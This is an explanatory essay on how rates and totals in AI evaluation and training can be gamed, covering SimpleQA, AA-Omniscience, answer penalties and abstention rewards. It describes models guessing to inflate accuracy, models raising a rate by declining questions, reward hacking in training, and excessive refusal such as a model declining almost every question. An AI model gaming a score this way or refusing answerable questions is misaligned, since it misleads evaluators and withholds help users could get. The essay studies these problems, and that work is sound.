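# Ratio metrics and total metrics in AI training and evaluation, and how each can be gamed

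## What rates and totals reward

Developers and researchers usually judge an AI system by running it on many items and reducing the results to one number. The items may be exam questions, programming tasks, user requests, or individual factual statements in a long answer. The number tends to be either a ratio or a total. A ratio metric, or rate, divides one count by another, such as correct answers by answers given. A total metric adds up results without dividing by the number of attempts, as when a company reports how many software flaws its system has found. These numbers appear in company announcements and public rankings, and developers also use them in training, where they influence how the system behaves.

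A system can raise a rate by leaving out the items it does badly on, and it can raise a total by producing more items of little worth. Leaving items out works only when the denominator is variable, meaning that it depends on what the system or its evaluators do. Examples are the number of questions a system chose to answer and the number of tasks left after an evaluator throws out the ones that crashed. A test of 500 tasks that counts every blank as a failure has a denominator fixed in advance, which the system cannot change.

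### The marginal tests

A little algebra shows which items are worth adding or removing under each kind of score. Let $N$ be the total of successes and $D$ the total number of items, and let a single item contribute $n$ to the top and $d$ to the bottom. In plain counting $d$ is 1 and $n$ is either 1 or 0, but the same letters can stand for profit and capital, or for anything else that adds up. As long as some items remain, removing one raises the rate when

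$$\frac{N-n}{D-d} > \frac{N}{D} \iff D(N-n) > N(D-d) \iff \frac{n}{d} < \frac{N}{D}.$$

Removing an item raises the average exactly when the item's own ratio is below that average, and adding an item raises it when the item's ratio is above.

The condition for a total is much weaker. Adding an item raises $N$ whenever $n$ is positive, however large $d$ is. A net score falls between the rate and the total. It subtracts a penalty $p$ for each unit of $D$, giving $N - pD$, so an extra item changes the score by $n - pd$ and raises it only when $n$ exceeds $pd$.

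So an item raises a total if its success rate is above zero, a net score if it is above $p$, and a rate if it is above $N/D$. Unlike the other two, the threshold for a rate moves with past performance. A system that averages 90% improves its rate by dropping items on which it succeeds 85% of the time, while a system that averages 30% would improve its rate by adding them. Each removal also raises the average, which leaves more items below it. If the system keeps removing them, only the best item remains, or the few tied for best.

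### Sixty successes in a hundred

Suppose a system handles 100 items and succeeds on 60 of them. The table shows how four changes to the set of items affect its rate and its total when its skill stays the same.

| Change | Successes (the total) | Items | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Drop 20 failures | 60 | 80 | 75% |
| Drop 20 items, half of them successes | 50 | 80 | 62.5% |
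| Add 50 items with 10 successes | 70 | 150 | 47% |
| Add 50 trivial items, all successes | 110 | 150 | 73% |

If a model succeeds on 60 of 100 items, dropping 20 failures raises its success rate from 60% to 75% without adding any successes. This is called denominator shrinking, which means raising a rate by removing items that would have scored below the average. It can also do harm by removing good results. If ten of the 20 dropped items are successes, the rate still rises to 62.5%, because the dropped items' success rate of 50% is below the original 60%.

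A system can also remove items itself by choosing which ones to decline. This selective abstention isn't always an exploit, since most people would rather hear "I don't know" than a falsehood. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B, a small language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own), with a reward that was the same for admitting uncertainty as for answering correctly. Afterwards the model declined 55.2% of the questions in a factual test called PopQA, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Although the rate nearly doubled, the total fell from up to 22 right answers per 100 questions to about 18. The change was probably good for users, because the model mostly declined questions it would otherwise have got wrong, but nobody could learn that from the rate alone.

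Adding 50 weak items has the opposite effect from dropping failures, raising the total from 60 to 70 and lowering the rate to 47%. The ten extra successes are a plain gain if the other forty items burden nobody, but usually somebody has to read, check or pay for them. A net score accounts for this burden by subtracting a set amount for each item. The new batch yields 0.2 successes per item, so it raises the net score if the amount subtracted per item is below 0.2 and lowers it if the amount is higher. Raising a total with items of little or no value is called volume inflation, and it long predates computers. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so makes the number of questions asked part of the grade. Students would then likely ask many questions that get in the way of learning.

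Padding, the last row of the table, raises a rate by adding easy, trivial or irrelevant items that count as successes. Manheim remarks that in schools, a student who takes easier classes will, all else equal, get higher grades, and that a college that selects on grades may admit students who care more about grades than about learning. Padding also raises the total, so switching from rates to totals does not prevent it.

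Rates can mislead even when nobody is gaming them. Erik Bernhardsson's blog post *Ratio metrics*, about product experiments at the music service Spotify, gives the example of average session length. If a change brings 10% more sessions and 5% more listening time, people are listening more, but the average session is about 4.5% shorter. Similarly, the share of songs that listeners skip can improve because half-interested users have left. The post recommends totals instead, such as total time or total clicks. That goes a bit far, because a designer can raise total clicks by making people click three times for what used to take one click. The post also makes an exception for ratios with a "static denominator", such as the number of registered users in each test group, and this exception seems sounder than the general rule.

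### Accuracy with and without the blanks

Accuracy, perhaps the most familiar score for language models, comes in two versions that reward opposite behavior. In one, every question counts, so accuracy on a 500-question test is $N/500$, where $N$ is the number of right answers. Because the denominator is constant, this rate ranks systems exactly as the total $N$ does. It also rewards guessing as a total does, since any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score.

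*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining when a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing. Whatever the test-taker believes, at least one possible answer has a probability above zero of being right, so its expected score is above zero, while an abstention scores zero. An earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), compares two models. Model A signals its uncertainty correctly and never makes anything up. Model B is similar but guesses whenever it is unsure, and it scores higher than Model A under right-or-wrong grading.

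Accuracy on attempted questions ignores blanks, which reverses the incentive. An answer now helps only if its chance of being right exceeds the system's current average. A system at 80% would lower its expected score by answering a question it has a 70% chance of getting right, although many users would be glad of that answer. A system can score 100% by answering a single question it is sure of. As Kalai and colleagues note, a model that outputs only "I don't know" makes no errors. Its accuracy on attempted questions is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. A rate over attempted questions therefore means little without the coverage, the share of all questions that the system answered.

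A penalty for wrong answers puts the bar wherever the test's makers want it. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. With $N$ right answers out of $D$ attempts, the score is

$$N - L(D-N) = (1+L)\left(N - \frac{L}{1+L}\,D\right).$$

Up to a constant factor, this is the earlier net score with a deduction of $L/(1+L)$ per attempt. Answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above $L/(1+L)$, which Kalai and colleagues call the correctness threshold. A penalty of $L = 1$ makes the threshold 50%, $L = 3$ makes it 75%, and $L = 9$ makes it 90%.

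The algebra does not determine the correct penalty. In the same paper's comparison, inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than inventing a capacity limit for an elevator. A single value of $L$ for a whole test will therefore be too harsh for some questions and too lenient for others.

### The same trouble in business

Accountants faced this problem long before language models existed. Return on investment (ROI) divides a business division's profit by the capital invested in it. According to the biographical study *Donaldson Brown (1885–1965)*, ROI was the best-known contribution of Brown, who ran finance at General Motors in the early 1920s, and by the 1950s it had become a dominant tool of financial management in industrial corporations.

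A manager whose bonus depends on ROI faces the marginal test for a rate, with profit as $n$ and capital as $d$. In an example from *divisional performance management*, teaching material from the international accounting body ACCA, a division earns 15.9% on its capital and is considering a project that would return 12%. The owners would gain from the project because its return exceeds the 10% target rate, which is based on the company's cost of capital. The manager rejects it because it would lower the division's average. A manager can also raise ROI by shrinking the denominator. In an example from ACCA's *performance measurement*, a manager can do this by selling assets that earn 13%, even though that is more than the cost of capital.

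The proposed fix was residual income, which is profit minus a charge for the capital used. It has the form $N - pD$, with the cost of capital as the price $p$. At a price of 10%, the 12% project adds to residual income, so the manager takes it. ACCA illustrates the difference in scale with a loan at 10% interest. Borrowing 100 and investing it at 25% leaves 15 a year, while borrowing a million and investing it at 15% leaves 50,000 a year.

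The classic textbook comparison, which David Solomons published in 1965, has three projects. The best one has a high return, the middle one returns more than the firm's overall cost of capital, and the weakest returns less than that but more than the interest on debt. A manager who maximizes earnings takes all three, because interest is the only charge for capital that earnings include. A manager who maximizes residual income takes the best and the middle one. A manager who maximizes ROI may take only the best, but if the firm has other business, the choice depends on the average return it already earns.

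*How Does Residual Income Affect Investment?* (Balachandran, 2006) tested Solomons's argument on firms that began using residual income in executive pay between 1986 and 1998. Of those with usable records, 67 had previously based pay on earnings and 56 on ROI. The firms as a whole showed no change in investment, but investment fell among those that had used earnings and rose among those that had used ROI, as Solomons predicted. The difference between the groups remained under several sets of statistical controls. The change within each group was weaker, and in some versions of the test it was not significant, so the study supports the claim that managers respond to the denominator but does not establish how strongly.

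Residual income also has drawbacks. It has the usual weakness of a total, which is that a large division will generally show more of it than a small one just because of its size. Calculating it also requires a cost of capital, which ACCA calls difficult to calculate. Test makers face the same difficulty when choosing a penalty for wrong answers.

### From score to training reward

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 essay on the auditing of British universities, *'Improving ratings'*. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes one form of the law, extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes a system outside the range where the measure and the goal were correlated. Accuracy on attempted questions is a fair example.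 Among systems that answer nearly every question, higher accuracy indicates more knowledge, but it may not once a system has learned to leave questions unanswered. Manheim recommends "pre-gaming" a proposed metric, or imagining in advance how people could game it, and the marginal tests are a quick way to do that for any score built from sums and ratios.

In AI training, a measure can become a target mechanically. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more probable, repeating the cycle many times. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three common sources of the reward: a second model that learns to predict human raters' preferences between pairs of answers, an AI judge that replaces the raters,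 and an automatic checker that runs a program's tests or compares a mathematical result with the known one. The algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, even if the model has no desire for a high score. This can include behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, which researchers call reward hacking.

A score can also shape a system without being used as its reward. Developers compare versions by their test results and keep the better ones. Kalai and colleagues write that scores are "effectively optimized" in this way, through the choice of data, architectures and algorithms.

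Who controls the denominator also matters in training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* describes the standard reward for short factual questions, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an expression of uncertainty. The trainers choose the questions, so the denominator is fixed and the reward encourages guessing. If the reward is instead the share of claims in a long answer that are true, the model sets the denominator by how many claims it makes.

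## Short factual questions: three scores that rank models differently

A short factual question, such as who won a certain award in 2010, has one right answer. A model can answer it correctly, answer it wrongly, or decline. Let $C$, $W$ and $B$ be the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and blanks on a test of $T$ questions, and let $A = C + W$ be the number of questions the model attempts. The common scores are all computed from these counts, but they often rank different models first.

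### What counts as an answer

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions. People wrote the questions, and each one stayed in the test only if a second person independently gave the same answer. To make the test hard, OpenAI also required that at least one of four answers from its own models be wrong. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the questions are faulty.

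Another language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The line between the last two matters because a model can sometimes avoid an incorrect grade by hedging a numerical answer. The grading instructions give the example of a paper with 120,000 citations, for which "100k" is incorrect but "around 100k" counts as not attempted, even though the extra word tells the reader nothing more and doesn't admit that the model lacks the answer. Hedging doesn't help with names, so a model that gives the wrong footballer and adds that it isn't sure is still graded incorrect.

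Wei and colleagues report both accuracy, $C/T$, and accuracy on attempted questions, $C/A$. To get a single number they take the harmonic mean of the two, called the F-score:

$$F = \frac{2}{\frac{T}{C} + \frac{A}{C}} = \frac{2C}{T + A}.$$

The table shows five of the eight models they tested, in percent. The last column subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Blank | Right among attempted | F | Right minus wrong |
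|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 47.0 | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.6 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 44.5 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.7 | 8.6 | −81.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 20.6 | 8.2 | −14.5 |

(The paper prints 38.0 for GPT-4o's accuracy on attempted questions. That must be a slip, since 38.2 out of 99.0 is 38.6%.)

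OpenAI's o1-preview ranks first on all three scores, but the order behind it changes. GPT-4o is second on accuracy over all questions and third on accuracy over attempted questions, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which left a third of the test blank. On right minus wrong answers, GPT-4o falls to fourth, below Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that answered only about one question in twenty correctly. Whether this last ranking makes sense depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Someone who can check the answers would be better off with GPT-4o, which gave more than seven times as many right answers as Haiku. Someone who acts on every answer without checking might do better with Haiku, or with no model at all.

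### How low the F-score sets the bar

The F-score looks like a compromise between two flawed rates, but it still rewards a lot of guessing. Suppose a model is about to leave a question blank, and its best guess has a chance $q$ of being right. Guessing adds $q$ to $C$ on average and 1 to $A$, while $T$ stays the same. The guess raises the expected score when

$$\frac{2(C + q)}{T + A + 1} > \frac{2C}{T + A} \iff q > \frac{C}{T + A} = \frac{F}{2}.$$

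So the bar for guessing is half the model's current F-score.

Wei and colleagues warn of this weakness themselves and credit Adam Kalai with pointing it out. They say the F-score rewards a model for guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure. The main text limits this warning to models that perform below 50%, while the appendix proves it for any model. The proof is correct but considers only a 50% chance. A model gains from any guess whose chance of being right is above $F/2$, which is never more than 50% because $F$ cannot exceed 1. Among the models they tested, this threshold is 22.4% for o1-preview, whose F-score is 44.8%, and 4.1% for Claude 3 Haiku. The incentive to guess is therefore much stronger than their warning suggests, and it is strongest for models with the lowest F-scores.

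In the bottom two rows of the table, GPT-4o mini answered nearly everything and got 90.5% of the test wrong, while Claude 3 Haiku got 19.6% wrong. The F-score still ranks GPT-4o mini slightly higher, 8.6 to 8.2. For a given number of right answers, the F-score is lowest when every other answer is wrong, where it equals plain accuracy, and highest when the model makes no errors, where it is still less than twice the accuracy. A model that answers 5.1% of the questions correctly can therefore score at most 9.7.

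Caution counts for more among stronger models. Wei and colleagues give the example of a model that answers every question and gets 30% right, which gives it an F-score of 30%. A model that is right on 80% of its attempts can match that score by answering only about 19% of the whole test correctly. It would make about five errors per hundred questions, compared with seventy for the first model. Accuracy alone would rank the first model well ahead, so the F-score is a modest improvement.

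*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, removing duplicates and wrong reference answers and rebalancing the topics. It kept an F-score as the headline metric, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 55.6. At that score, a guess raises the F-score on average if its chance of being right is above 27.8%.

### AA-Omniscience and the hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a test called AA-Omniscience in November 2025. It began with 6,000 questions on 42 subjects, from law and health to software engineering, which a language model wrote from academic and industry sources. Artificial Analysis (2025) scores a right answer +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. The net score, which it first called an index, is the average on a scale from −100 to 100, or $100(C - W)/T$. The company also reports accuracy, $C/T$,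 and what it calls the hallucination rate, which divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct:

$$H = \frac{W}{T - C}.$$

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models initially scored above zero on the net score, and that Google's Gemini 3 Pro was well ahead at 13 points, mainly because it knew more than the others. Scores have risen a lot since then. The table shows the leader on each measure at three dates in 2026. For hallucination rate, the leader is the model with the lowest rate.

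| Date | Net score | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| Early November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

Each time, a different model led each of the three measures. The November figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones because they come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, for which Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

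The published numbers can roughly explain why the scores disagree. GPT-5.5, the most accurate model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* in April, had an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20. It must therefore have got about 37% of the questions wrong and declined to answer about 6%. So when it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer about 86% of the time instead of saying it didn't know.

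The November leaders are more closely matched. Claude Fable 5.1 had 68% right and a net score of 46, which implies about 22% wrong and 10% unanswered. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply about 59% right and 5% wrong, with the rest unanswered. Carbon's share of right answers was nine points lower than Fable's, and its share of wrong answers was 17 points lower. The F-score would be about 72% for both. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts $L$ points, Fable is ahead when $L$ is below roughly 0.54, as in accuracy ($L = 0$), and Carbon is ahead when $L$ is above that, as in the net score ($L = 1$).

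The leader on the third score, the hallucination rate, is harder to take seriously. In September Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B first at 1%, followed by G9v3-3B at 12%. Their names suggest about one and three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. A model that small can answer only a few of the questions correctly, so to keep its rate at 1% it must have declined nearly all the rest. Declining is honest and much better than inventing answers, but a program that prints "I don't know" for every question would score 0% and rank first.

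### When learning more looks like lying more

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns more and makes no new errors. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong and leaves 40 blank. Its rate is 20%, because it got 10 wrong out of the 50 it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the 40 questions it left blank, and nothing else changes, it gets 80 right and 10 wrong and leaves 10 blank. Its rate rises to 10 out of 20, or 50%, while its net score rises from 40 to 70.

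The denominator is $T - C$, the number of questions the model did not get right, so it shrinks when the model gets more questions right. Here the questions removed from the denominator had been left blank, so removing them raises the rate. A model can also lower its rate by not answering questions it knows. If the original model leaves 20 of the 50 questions it knows blank, its wrong answers become 10 out of 70 and the rate improves from 20% to 14%, but its net score falls from 40 to 20.

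Answering a question instead of leaving it blank can never improve the hallucination rate. A wrong answer adds one to the numerator, and a right answer subtracts one from the denominator, so even an answer that is sure to be right makes the rate worse if the model has made any error elsewhere. Someone who trained or selected models on this rate alone would end up with a model that answers nothing.

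The rate is still useful to someone asking about an obscure subject. Artificial Analysis describes it as showing how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined. A model that answers 95% of a test correctly and guesses on the rest makes few errors overall, but it doesn't warn the user when it is guessing. Among models with the same accuracy, $T - C$ is the same, so the rate ranks them exactly as a count of wrong answers would. The problem arises when a public ranking uses the rate to compare a model that gets two thirds of the answers right with one that gets hardly any right.

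### A bar set by the cost of an error

A penalty of $L$ for each wrong answer avoids these moving thresholds. It fixes the threshold for answering at $t = L/(1+L)$, the value of $q$ at which an answer's expected score, $q - (1-q)L$, is zero. Kalai and colleagues trace the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it.

A test can also give partial credit for blanks instead of penalizing errors. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a blank scores $t$ and a wrong answer scores 0. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1 - t$ gives 1, 0 and $-t/(1-t)$, which equals $-L$. With $t = 0.75$, earning three quarters of a point for a blank creates the same incentive as losing three points for an error. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to follow. If a blank earns 75% of a point, a test-taker should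 answer only when more than 75% sure.

The size of the penalty also affects how the test ranks models. On the SimpleQA figures above, a penalty of 9 gives o1-preview about −390 points per hundred questions and Claude 3 Haiku about −171. This reverses their order, and both score far below the 0 they would get for answering nothing. Wei and colleagues note that a positive score at this penalty requires at least 90% accuracy on attempted questions, which none of their models came near. When every model scores below zero, a harsh penalty mostly favors the one that answered the fewest questions.

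Following the rule also requires a usable estimate of $q$. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, answers with higher stated confidence were right more often, but the models consistently overstated their chances of being right. They also asked each question 100 times and took the most frequent answer. For o1-preview, how often an answer recurred roughly matched how often such answers were right, so the frequency was a fairly good estimate of $q$.

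### The better guesser and the more careful model

Kalai and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA to show what accuracy rewards. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer 63.2%. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and declined only 2.6%. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, despite making nearly four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini scores higher on accuracy among attempted questions (43% to 21%) and on the F-score (23.4% to 20.9%).

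They then told both models that only right answers would earn credit, so each should make its best guess. GPT-5-mini now declined 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. Without this instruction, o4-mini had scored higher on accuracy because it guessed more often.

In the same figures, GPT-5-mini attempted about 62 more questions per hundred and got about six more right, so the extra guesses succeeded roughly 9% of the time. In the ordinary setting it had been declining questions it really didn't know. The guesses raised its accuracy but would have lowered its F-score from 23.4% to 22.0%. The $F/2$ rule predicts this drop, because extra guesses would have raised the F-score only if more than 11.7% of them were right.

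If most tests reward guessing, a developer who wants good results has a reason to prefer the o4-mini style. Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten benchmarks taken from four well-known leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, including graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. The exception was WildBench, which has a language model rate replies to real users from 1 to 10. But its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so an invented answer may well score higher than "I don't know".

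Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and blanks matter less for some of them because a wrong proof or a broken program can be easier to detect than a wrong birthday. But these were the tests that developers quoted in their announcements. At least one prominent ranking now includes a score that penalizes wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in its overall index.

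### Telling the model the penalty

A model cannot adjust to penalties unless it is told how its answers will be scored. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose including the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. In February 2026 they tested this on four leading models of the time, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

They also tested whether each way of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a technique that reduces errors. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if they don't, it abstains. Each cell in the table shows the average score without this check and then with it.

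| Model | Rule not stated, $L=0$ | Rule not stated, $L=1$ | Rule stated, $L=0$ | Rule stated, $L=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

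The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. The share of wrong answers is the first column minus the second. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% but also cut right answers by ten percentage points. Most people would call that a good trade, but a developer judged on accuracy would reject it.

With the rule stated, the check helps every model at every penalty. The gain at $L = 0$ doesn't show that abstaining helps, though, because abstaining is pointless there and the researchers used a different check, which picks the better of the two answers. The second column shows that a penalty favours the check even when the model isn't told about the penalty. With the check in place, stating the rule adds only 0.02 to 0.05 at $L = 1$. Stating it makes a larger difference to models without the check, raising Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22.

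At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt told them the rule. They would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, although the prompt asked the model to answer only when it was more than 75% sure. The models almost always abstained more as the threshold rose, so the instruction had some effect, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, meaning that the models overestimated how likely their answers were to be right. The models may instead have estimated their chances fairly well but failed to compare them properly with the threshold in the prompt. Average scores are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

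They also concede that ordinary users rarely attach a confidence threshold to a question. In everyday use, a model that behaves well under stated rules must still estimate how much a wrong answer would matter.

### Following the wording and not the number

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models that abstain under a stated rule are applying that rule. The main tests used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of its later training, for 12 versions in total. The prompts used the wording of Kalai and colleagues, with the threshold $t$ written in. Some also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

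On 500 questions with the threshold at 75%, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a stricter threshold should increase abstention if it has any effect. Even when the prompt contained no scoring rule, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

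Abstention already stood at 93% with the threshold at 50%, which left little room for it to rise, but Moon found that raising the threshold also had little effect where there was more room. Without the extra line, abstention was low and still didn't rise with the threshold. With the line, four other models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, abstained on 38% to 66% of the questions, and the higher threshold changed those rates by at most 3.4 points. Changing the wording of the rule had a much larger effect. At the same 75% threshold, two paraphrases produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

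The decisions were also inconsistent on individual questions. A model that declines a question at a 50% threshold should not answer it at 90%, unless the stated threshold changes its confidence in the answer. Across five thresholds and without the extra line, such reversals occurred on 1.4% to 40.1% of questions, depending on the version.

Moon then tested whether the models lacked a good estimate of their chances or failed to use one. The prompt showed the model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the rule, then asked whether to answer or abstain, so the model only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where perfect rule-following scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. For most of them, better knowledge of their own chances would probably not have been enough to make them follow the rule. The evidence is less clear for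 two of the four model families, whose decisions depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the probability in the prompt.

The high abstention rate also meant losing correct answers. One finished model, OLMo 3 7B, declined 483 of the 500 questions at a threshold of 50% with the extra line in place. When the prompt told it to answer regardless, it got 32% of those 483 right. An evaluator who looked only at the abstention rate might have praised the model for its caution.

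A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. This guarantees that the model answers less as the stakes rise, but not that it declines the right questions. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, converted the response into a probability using questions with known answers, and kept only the answers above $t$. Averaged over the 12 versions, this kept 46% of the answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The method clearly scored better than the extra line at 50%, but there was no clear difference at 75%. When the questions used for the conversion came from a different trivia collection than the test questions, the method did worse than the extra line at 75%.

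These results may not extend to the largest models. The four that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, under nearly the same wording. For comparison, Moon ran the four finished small models on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, and none abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%. Larger models may also be better at comparing two numbers, since in three model families the larger model responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. But two of the mid-sized models that did fairly well at this, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, barely changed how often they declined real questions.

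Large models don't follow the rule closely either. At penalties of 3 and 9, they scored lower than if they had answered nothing. Moon also cites a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when told to answer anything it was at least 10% sure of. That was too cautious, so overconfidence can't be the only reason large models depart from the rule. The test with supplied probabilities could help show whether the models estimate probabilities badly or apply the rule badly, but Moon ran it only on open models of up to 32 billion parameters.

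## Rewarding abstention during training

Models respond only loosely to a penalty stated in the prompt. Developers can instead build the penalty into the reward, so that training changes how readily the model answers. The effect depends on how the reward for abstaining compares with the reward for a wrong answer and, less obviously, on how the training algorithm uses rewards to update the model.

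### Losing the habit of declining

The simplest reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) used it to train four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unsolvable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined 1% or less after training.

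All the training problems originally had solutions, so declining to answer never earned a point. The researchers then replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, made, for example, by deleting a number the solver needs, and gave a point for declining those. As a result, the share of unsolvable word problems that the models declined rose to between 79% and 85% for three of them, but only to 4% for the smallest. Accuracy on ordinary mathematics tests mostly fell by five percentage points or less, though it fell by as much as ten on a set of 40 competition problems.

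This remedy still doesn't penalize a wrong answer more than an abstention. Suppose a problem has probability $u$ of being unanswerable, and the model would solve it with probability $q$ if it is answerable. Declining earns $u$ on average, and answering earns $(1-u)q$. When the question clearly has an answer, $u$ is zero, and a guess with any chance of being right beats declining, just as before.

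The model also declined more often outside mathematics. On factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from declining 9% to 99%. But a model that declined every question would score 100% on that test, and all five tests with answerable questions were in mathematics. The tests therefore don't rule out that the model also declines many ordinary factual questions.

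### Giving abstention its own score

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two rewards. One gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The other is the same except that it gives 0 for an abstention, which makes it the net score from the previous section with a penalty of 1.

They trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to the same question and compares them. It converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage,

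$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)},$$

and makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. Suppose a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer. Under the right-or-wrong reward both earn −1, so neither has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the pair. Under the three-valued reward they earn 0 and −1, which become advantages of +1 and −1, and the model becomes more likely to abstain. If the group instead consists of an abstention and a right answer, the abstention becomes less likely.

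The table shows results in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model could also read retrieved documents.

| Training reward | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Right or wrong | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 20.8 |
| Three-valued | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 |

The right-or-wrong reward again almost eliminated abstention. The three-valued reward produced 3.7 fewer right answers per hundred questions but also about 20 fewer wrong ones, a tradeoff most users would accept.

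Wei and colleagues also tried giving an abstention −0.5 or +0.5 instead of 0. If an abstention earns $a$ and the model has probability $q$ of being right, answering has the higher expected reward when $2q - 1 > a$. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 therefore set the threshold for answering at 25%, 50% and 75%, and the models trained with them declined 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions. Wei and colleagues recommend 0 because it gave the highest score for right minus wrong answers, but that score is the same as the reward with $a = 0$, so the comparison favors that setting. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a 75% threshold, the model trained with +0.5 would score about +3 per hundred questions and the recommended one about −2.

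In one variation, a simple rule-based checker replaced the language model that graded answers during training. With the same three-valued reward, the trained model declined about 96% of the questions and got almost none right. This probably happened because the strict checker rejected correct answers with unexpected wording, so answering earned less reward than it should have.

### How a penalty can lead to total refusal

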